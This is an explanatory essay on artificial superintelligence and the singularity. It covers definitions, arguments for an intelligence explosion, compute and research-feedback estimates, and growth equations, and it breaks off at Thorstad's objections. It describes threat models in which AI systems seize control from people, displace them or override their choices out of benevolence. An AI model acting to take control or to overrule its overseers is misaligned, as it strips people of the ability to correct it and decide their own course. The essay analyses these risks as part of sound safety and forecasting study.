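# Artificial superintelligence and the technological singularity: why some expect them to end human agency

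## What do superintelligence, the singularity and the end of human agency mean?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or direct. People usually discuss the two ideas together because an AI smarter than its designers could take over the work of designing AI. Some researchers also conclude that people would soon stop deciding what happens to them.

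People disagree about whether superintelligence would end human agency partly because they use the terms differently. "Superintelligence" can mean a machine that outperforms the best chemist and the best novelist individually, or one that outperforms whole research fields. "Singularity" has at least three senses. People could also lose their agency in very different ways, some violent and some quite comfortable.

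### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the median human in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. The term "human-level" will probably describe the first such system poorly. Current models already outperform people at many tasks but lack breadth, so a model that reaches the median at nearly all tasks will be far above it at many of them.

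Definitions of artificial superintelligence (ASI) differ mainly in whom the machine must outperform. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest definition still in common use, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good's "ultraintelligent machine" can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so it must outperform the cleverest individual in each field. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also allowed for a collective form, which an EA Forum entry describes as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system.

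Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Even ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 working years over that period, roughly the effort of an entire specialised field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with no limit on tools they could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Excelling in one field is not enough. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked together on the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026.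 That result is superhuman in mathematics, but it does not meet the rest of the definition.

A machine could meet Good's definition and still fall well short of DeepMind's. It might out-think every living lawyer and general individually but lose to a government, because a government pools the work of very many people. Of the differences between the definitions, this one matters most for who would hold power. However, DeepMind's stricter definition makes it harder to support a claim that superintelligence is near.

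Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. Chess is a rough example. For some years a strong player working with a computer could beat the computer alone, but today the player adds almost nothing. This standard is probably higher than the one about experts, and much higher if people can keep extending their own abilities with AI long after AI has surpassed unaided humans.

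They set the definition aside because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking to the system's work, they write, people would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. The point is fair, but it assumes that people would still decide what the system is used for, which the argument about human agency puts in doubt. The obsolescence test measures only what people contribute to the system's answers, not whether they choose the questions.

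### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

People worried about accelerating technology before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of the idea, goes back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. The word "singularity" came later, from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by a friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

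Von Neumann's remark survives only in Ulam's paraphrase, which doesn't mention thinking machines. The phrase "essential singularity" has a technical meaning that both men knew. Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than settling down or just growing to infinity. It is impossible to tell whether von Neumann meant anything so exact.

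In a 1959 report, excerpted on the quotations page *Irving John Good*, Good expected that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to "give them the aim of serving human beings". In a lighter tone, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and that there should eventually be a single machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

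Good's 1965 essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In its best-known sentence, he calls the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, since the machine could do the later inventing itself. The sentence is often quoted without its ending, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the fuller text, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

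This condition is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to keep it docile. Researchers now call this the problem of alignment, meaning the match between an AI system's aims and what its makers, or people in general, want. Having aims need not imply having feelings. Good pointed out that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive. "Alignment" is ambiguous in two ways that matter. A system may match its owner's wishes and nobody else's. It may also aim at human flourishing without being docile in Good's sense, because it judges that it knows better than people do how to bring that about.

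Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used von Neumann's word "singularity" for the arrival of machines like Good's. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He also rejected Good's hope, arguing that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

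Vinge thought people, as well as AI, could become superhuman. Two of his four routes to superhumanity were closer links between people and computers and improvements to the human brain. He called a human-like mind running a million times faster "weak" superhumanity. "Strong" superhumanity would differ in kind, not only in speed, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast it ran, would produce a single human insight.

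### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vinge's essay made the word "singularity" popular but also made its meaning less clear. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), a short taxonomy of the idea, found several meanings in that essay alone and noted that some critics would rather drop the term. Three meanings are worth distinguishing: a limit to prediction, runaway progress and a mathematical infinity.

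Vinge stressed the limit to prediction. He described a singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In an earlier essay, from 1983, he compared it to the centre of a black hole. Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

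Taken strictly, this meaning undermines all confident forecasts, including pessimistic ones, yet Vinge states flatly in his own abstract that the human era will end. The two claims are compatible only if some things remain predictable. For example, a spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. Someone who thinks people would lose control to a superintelligence needs a general reason of that sort, because unpredictability alone doesn't provide one.

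Most people now use "singularity" to mean runaway progress. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Good's "intelligence explosion" is also a form of runaway progress, in which AI speeds up AI development so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The two forecasts differ somewhat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished the "accelerating change" school, which holds that technology follows smooth and therefore predictable curves, from the "event horizon" and "intelligence explosion" schools. LessWrong associates the three with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Anyone who puts a date on the singularity and then describes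 life after it is adopting Kurzweil's view over Vinge's, often without realizing it.

The mathematical infinity comes from equations for growth. Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability. If *A* grows at a rate proportional to itself, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that the rate is proportional to the square of *A*:

dA/dt = kA², which gives A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

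Here *A₀* is the starting level and *k* is a constant. Now each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months, then three, and because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, capability passes every finite level within two years. The curve has a vertical asymptote at t = 1/(kA₀), and mathematicians call that point a singularity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that any researcher in the field expects the infinity to occur. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then, when a limit missing from the model takes effect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed last month with a little over eight billion people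 alive. The curve had described the past rather well, but it stopped fitting when birth rates fell. Such a model can still be informative over the stretch where it fits, and for AI that stretch might cover an enormous range of capability.

The argument that people would lose their agency also holds if growth is merely very fast and never becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues observe that people commonly use "singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off, with or without an asymptote.

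### What it would mean for human agency to end

Human agency is people's ability, individually and collectively, to form aims, choose between real options and have those choices determine what happens. People can lose any one of these and keep the others. Someone whose every wish comes from another person's persuasion still makes choices, but the aims are hardly their own. A voter in a one-party state has aims but no real options. A town council can vote on a motorway that is already under construction, but the vote won't affect whether it is built. Klainerman, a mathematician sceptical of most claims in this area, says that intelligence tests don't measure the capacity for "choosing worthwhile goals" and for judging when to persist with them, change direction or give up. That capacity is the first part of agency, and a high score on problem-solving is not evidence of it.

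A society has agency when its members can decide on a direction, through elections, courts, bargaining or argument, and things then move that way. Individuals can have agency even when their society does not. Passengers on a cruise ship choose their dinner, company and excursions, but not the ship's course. Similarly, people could keep a great deal of private choice in a world where no electorate or government could change anything large.

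Neither kind of agency has ever been complete. Epidemics, markets and wars constantly override people's choices, and most people in history had little say over their rulers. So "the end of human agency" has to mean more than a reduction, namely that people as a whole lose the ability to determine large outcomes and cannot get it back. This could happen in four rather different ways.

The plainest meaning of "the end of human agency" is extinction. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

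In a seizure of control, people survive, but one or more AI systems take over the important decisions against people's will. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and pointed to the various ways in which people treat animals. A few people with an obedient superintelligence could also seize control, in which case only they would keep their agency.

In gradual displacement, AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government one function at a time, without a takeover, and people lose influence as they lose those functions. More recent literature calls this gradual disempowerment. Vinge reported an early version of the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who said of nanotechnology that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens.

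The last possibility is rule by a well-meaning machine. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods". In Good's 1962 essay, machines offer political and economic advice, and people take it if it is sensible and comes in sufficiently impressive boxes. Many people might welcome such an arrangement, and it is debatable whether they would lose anything important. But they would lose agency in the sense above, because what they wanted would happen only if the machine allowed it.

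### The argument in outline

The case for expecting one of these endings has a simple form:

1. Superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI.
2. A superintelligence would be more powerful than people, including their governments and companies.
3. Its aims would not, by default, leave people in charge.
4. So people would stop deciding what happens to them.

Those who expect machine intelligence to improve quickly rely on Good's argument that machines would design better machines. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short piece with the same title as the later book, gives the usual reason for expecting such machines to be powerful, which is that people dominate the Earth through their brains, not their muscles or teeth. The Singularity Institute, a research group that took this danger seriously early on, pointed to indifference rather than malice, since human survival uses up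 scarce resources that a machine may want for something else.

The list depends on two unstated assumptions, that somebody will build human-level AI and that nobody will stop or redirect what comes next. Vinge thought that nobody could stop it, but that people were free to set the starting conditions and might make the outcome less hostile to them. "By default" here means that people might still build a machine whose aims leave them in charge, but that this would take deliberate work that could fail.

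The premises about power and aims carry the conclusion between them. If superintelligence arrived a century after human-level AI, people would still lose control to it, only later. What a fast arrival removes is the time to notice a mistake and correct it. The four endings lean on the premises to different degrees:

| Ending | Superintelligence comes soon | It is more powerful than people | Its aims do not leave people in charge |
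|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Not essential; makes correction harder | Needed | Needed in a strong form: the aims leave no room for human survival |
| Seizure of control | Not essential; makes correction harder | Needed | Needed: the machine does better by its own aims if people cannot overrule it |
| Gradual displacement | Not needed | A weaker claim will do: AI does people's work better or more cheaply | A weaker claim will do: nothing in the systems' aims protects people's say |
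| Rule by a well-meaning machine | Not essential | Needed | Needed in a mild form: the machine wants people to do well, and decides for them |

An objection that rules out one ending can therefore leave another possible. Proof that advanced AI would care about human welfare would rule out extinction but make rule by a well-meaning machine more likely. If AI systems were perfectly obedient, none would seize control on its own account, but they could still displace people by doing what their owners asked. Klainerman doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people supplying the new ideas. If that is right, the premise about speed fails and superintelligence may never come. Gradual displacement would still be possible, since it requires only machines good enough to take over the work that makes other people need us.

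## Why might superintelligence follow quickly from human-level AI?

The main reason to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI is that AI could take over the research that improves AI. I. J. Good made this argument briefly, and the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out its assumptions. Researchers have since made quantitative estimates, including how many automated researchers one company could run.

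### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine", at which point an explosion would occur. The better-known version from 1965 is hardly longer. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, outperforms the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
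2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step is hard to deny. The weak point is between the last two, because it isn't obvious that a machine that designs better than people do can improve on itself. Chalmers (2010) filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than any they can, and therefore better than itself.

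Good's argument treats "people" as a single designer. His machine need only outperform individuals, so it could still be a worse designer than the industry that built it. Modern versions of the argument avoid this problem by assuming many copies of the machine.

Good also started from a machine already more intelligent than the cleverest person, so he needed a separate reason to think that human-level AI would lead to one. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost", but he gave no calculation. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a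 small lizard. He thought a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but that a small further percentage would buy "the level of the baby Newton and better". On this view, the gap in intelligence between ordinary people and geniuses is small, and a machine that reached the ordinary level would soon surpass the geniuses.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His mistake about the date is only weak evidence about how quickly AI would improve once such a machine existed. He was closer on the design, since he expected "a very large artificial neural net" that would learn partly through reinforcement, as today's models do.

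### What Chalmers added

Chalmers divided the argument into three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Good's four steps cover only the final jump to superintelligence, and his remark about double the cost covers the shorter step from human level to just beyond it. Chalmers separated the two, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of inclination or active prevention. Good had written that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which did not allow for the possibility that people would decide to stop.

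Chalmers argued that AI could go beyond human level if it were built by an extendible method, meaning one that its makers can easily improve. Human reproduction is not extendible in this sense, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is brain simulation, since greater accuracy only brings the simulation closer to a human brain. Machine learning, which is how companies build AI today, does qualify, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Someone who rejects this step would have to believe that people are already about as intelligent as anything can easily become, or that our ability to build minds runs out at exactly our own level, and Chalmers found neither very plausible.

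The final jump to superintelligence depends on what David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. I. J. Good assumed this without stating it. If the thesis fails, each machine may improve on the last, but the total gain may stay small. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting point. The argument doesn't require the thesis to hold forever or for every kind of machine. A run of perhaps a hundred improvements in one family of systems could be enough.

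To conclude that the gap would be short, Chalmers needed a further premise, that machines beyond human level would run on hardware much faster than brains. Each later step would then take less time than people needed for the first. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. The length of the gap matters a great deal for human agency, because legislatures and courts can do a lot in twenty years but very little in six months. More recent writers mostly have months or a few years in mind.

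Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only an ability that helps in building systems with more of it, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities would then increase only if they tend to rise with that one. Chalmers found this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and he suggested that wisdom might be less closely tied to intelligence than calculation is. An explosion in programming ability could therefore produce machines that are excellent at research without being any wiser.

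### Why AI is unlikely to stop at human level

Human brains are hard to upgrade. Each one has to fit inside a skull and takes decades to train, and most of what a person has learned is lost when they die. An AI system is a program plus a stored memory, and Genewein and colleagues trace its main advantages over biological minds to this.

The most important reason is probably that AI systems can be copied exactly. Once a company has trained one for a job, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, all with the same skills and memories, whereas fifteen years of training produces only one surgeon. The company can also pause the copies or restore them from a backup.

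More computing power also lets an AI system think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. Current models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. AI systems can also share what they learn more easily than people, who pass on knowledge through speech and writing and lose much of it in the process. Identical AI systems can pool the adjustments that each would make to its internal settings after an experience, so all of them learn from what happened to one. These advantages grow with computing power, and AI systems benefit from better computers far more than people do.

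Digital systems also have some disadvantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, because they do not have to convert everything into digital form. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts precisely because they communicate so slowly, and that machines without that bottleneck may never need to form them. Systems trained mainly on human concepts might also be poor at inventing new ones. If so, individual AI systems could level off near human ability.

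Genewein and colleagues think that collections of AI systems would probably not level off at human level. They ask the reader to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that the collection would be superintelligent. Groups of people routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone. Vinge used the example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that speed doesn't make up for quality, but a dog can't do research at any speed, and people can. His argument is stronger against a billion copies of an average person than against a million copies of a good scientist.

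### Ten times more effective compute each year

The number of copies depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power available for AI, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three trends:

- **Hardware:** a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a trend that goes back six decades.
- **Spending:** investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade.
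- **Algorithms:** the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year.

The algorithmic trend is the least familiar. One way to measure it is by the computing power needed to train a model that matches the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition system. That requirement has fallen about threefold a year. A more recent estimate for modern AI models is about sixfold a year.

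Together the three trends give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year. Suppose the first human-level system is so expensive that its owner can run only a thousand copies. At that rate the owner could run ten thousand a year later and a million after three years, even if none of the copies did any AI research. Over ten years the growth would be ten-billion-fold, so for every copy of an AI system running today there could be more copies than there are people.

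Spending can't keep growing at that rate, though, because in ten years budgets would be more than nine thousand times their current size, far more than the world economy produces. Even without any growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, so even if the first human-level AI were extremely expensive, its cost would soon fall. At a fourfold yearly reduction, a task that costs $1 billion in computing power today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

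The errors in the three estimates also multiply, so the true rate could be well above or below ten. Ten times the effective compute does not mean ten times the intelligence. More advanced systems may need much more computing power per copy, which would use up part of the growth. The calculation supports the prediction of large numbers of human-level systems within a few years more strongly than the prediction of systems that are individually much cleverer.

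### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The most familiar is scaling, in which developers keep using more computing power, more data and larger models. It is the only route with a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues suspect that scaling would eventually lead to superintelligence if it continued, and that the harder question is whether the money, chips and energy would last.

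Another route is a new paradigm, a way of building AI that is very different from today's large neural networks trained mostly on human writing and practice tasks. Chips modelled on neurons are one possibility. Such breakthroughs are almost impossible to forecast, and researchers would probably look harder for them if scaling stopped working.

Superintelligence could also emerge from a collective of AI systems, such as a fully automated corporation, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others, but an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee. It is less clear how much a collective would gain if its members were all copies of one model, since human groups benefit from having members who know different things.

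The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. They can do this by writing better code, but also by producing better training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. A group of AI systems might also improve by specialising, then using the resources this saves to grow and specialise further.

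Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one may speed up the others. So even if scaling is nearly exhausted, AI could still move well beyond human level by another route. But the routes are not independent, because scaling, collectives and automated research all need large amounts of computing power. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow all three.

### The software loop

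Recursive self-improvement could make the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence very short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of how. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and working methods that go into AI, because a company can use a software improvement almost immediately.

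The loop can run without new chips or data centres. Suppose a company has automated all its research, and its million automated researchers discover how to run the same system on half the computing power. The company can now run two million on the same machines. With twice the staff, it may find the next improvement sooner, and that improvement enlarges the workforce again. An advance that makes each researcher more capable has a similar effect, because a better researcher does the work of several weaker ones.

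Technologies have sped up their own development before, as when better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. But people still did much of the work, and a tool that speeds up half of a job can at most halve the time it takes. As AI systems take over more of AI research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of it. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

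The loop of AI improving AI could start before AI reaches human level at most other tasks, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff do this research. Chalmers had already noted that a system well below human level overall could start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing its successors.

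Chan and colleagues estimate that the first automated workforce, running on one leading developer's computers, could be equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's computers can generate each day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of roughly ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

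The main assumption is that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but they might well cost more. The figure of 500,000 tokens measures how much the models wrote, and an AI system might have to write far more than that to match an expert's day of work. The estimate also uses all the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, there would still be 20,000 automated researchers, more than any AI company employs.

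It is harder to say whether they would achieve proportionately more. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. But losing nine-tenths of researchers may slow progress more than a tenfold increase would speed it up, since extra researchers can duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If so, a small gain in the quality of AI researchers might be worth more than a large gain in their number, which could also favour a fast transition.

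Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted in 2024 that hundreds of millions of human-level systems would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he put a decade's progress at a factor of 100,000 or more, slightly above what tripling every year for ten years would give. His estimate of the workforce's size is at or above the top of Chan and colleagues' range, and he said the acceleration would happen, while they say only that it might.

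### Chip design and chip production

If software improvements run out, AI could still improve the hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by what AI systems would be improving. Each has a built-in delay:

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay in each round | Obstacles to automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model; much less to refine an existing one | Fewest: the work is virtual and AI companies have the data |
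| Chip technology | Design better chips and better ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and produce enough new chips | Specialists pass on much of the knowledge in person, and experiments are physical |
| Chip production | Build and run more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | It takes advanced robotics and many kinds of physical work |

Improvements in chip technology take time to have an effect, mostly because so many older chips are already in use. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but a few better chips make little difference. Because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, Davidson and colleagues infer that chips of a new design would take about a year to match the existing stock. A developer that reserved more of the new chips for its own training could benefit sooner.

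The loops would probably start in the order shown, and the earlier ones would keep running as the later ones began. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software alone would keep accelerating after full automation, rising to about 75% with chip technology and about 90% with chip production as well. These figures leave out regulation and war, and rest partly on the judgement of a small group of researchers. Tom Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two works do not independently support each other.

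If the estimates are roughly right, the fastest loop is also the one most likely to fail. If it does, superintelligence could still follow from better chips and more factories, but over years rather than months. It would also be easier to see coming. A company could automate most of its software research without outsiders knowing, but new chip factories take years to build. They also depend on suppliers in several countries, including Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, so more governments and companies would have some say in what happened.

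## How fast could the acceleration go, and what would slow it?

Once AI systems do all of a company's AI research, every improvement they make to the software has two effects. The company can run more automated researchers on the same computers, which speeds up the next improvement. It has also used up one of the easier ideas, which slows the next improvement. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation economists use to describe these effects.

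### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in a whole economy. Ord writes it as follows, with ^ marking a power:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

When researchers apply it to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.
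- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers work alongside one another. At λ = 1, twice as many make twice as much progress. Below 1 they make less than that, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once *A* has doubled.

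With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as the easy ideas run out. Steady growth requires more and more researchers, and Jones thought a rising population had supplied them.

Full automation changes this, because the number of researchers then depends on the software. If *C* is the computing power available for research, then L = CA, and a company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. Putting CA in place of *L* gives

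dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on *A* is above 1, so the percentage growth rate rises as *A* rises. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, even though no person is holding the research back.

Researchers usually combine the two numbers into a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If a company doubles its research staff, efficiency grows faster at first, then slows as ideas get harder to find. By the time growth returns to its old rate, efficiency will have doubled r times. If r is greater than 1 and the researchers are AI systems, the efficiency gain more than doubles the workforce again, so growth never falls back to its old rate.

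Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, as do most researchers who estimate it. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.8 and Ord's exponent is 1.4.

Small differences in r matter a great deal. Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. The next three would take this many months:

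| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1.9 | 12 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Four doublings make the software sixteen times as efficient. That takes about five years at r = 0.8, a little over three at 1.2 and just under two at 1.9. Progress accelerates in both of the last two rows. At r = 1.2 the curve becomes infinite after nearly eight years, which would leave governments some time to react, but at 1.9 it does so two months after the fourth doubling.

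The equation describes an increase in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord suggests treating it as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. But it is a lower bound only if the labour is useful, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would do very little for AI research.

### Estimates of r

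Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest.

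These estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is only just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields start below it, at 0.73 and 0.38. Paper counts also miss a good deal of relevant research. Language models, for example, rely on a technique called residual connections, which owes much to computer vision work that a count of language papers leaves out. Computing power was also growing quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower. On the other hand, most such estimates ignore improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, and including those would raise r.

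Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on counting papers. From 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort and staff the other third, these figures put r at about 0.96, slightly below the threshold, so progress would slowly fade. But the rate of efficiency improvement is disputed, and the more recent estimate of sixfold a year raises r to nearly 1.6, enough for progress to accelerate.

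Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate under the paper-based estimates if nothing else held it back. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about today's pace. Each later doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. After eight or nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

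Most of the acceleration comes late. Eight and a half doublings would take a little over three years at today's pace, so the company would make only about twice the normal progress over the 17 months. But if the equation still held at that point, all the later doublings would take about two more months in total. Outsiders might see a year of fast but familiar progress, then a few weeks in which they could no longer keep up.

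The timetable is sensitive to its starting numbers. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio is about right even if the separate numbers are not. Keeping the ratio but limiting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Also using the lowest central estimate of r, 1.2, lengthens it to about three years, by which time the software would have to be a million times as efficient as at the start. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. However, the calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and so leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers replace a few thousand people.

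### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines were as far above people as people are above mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

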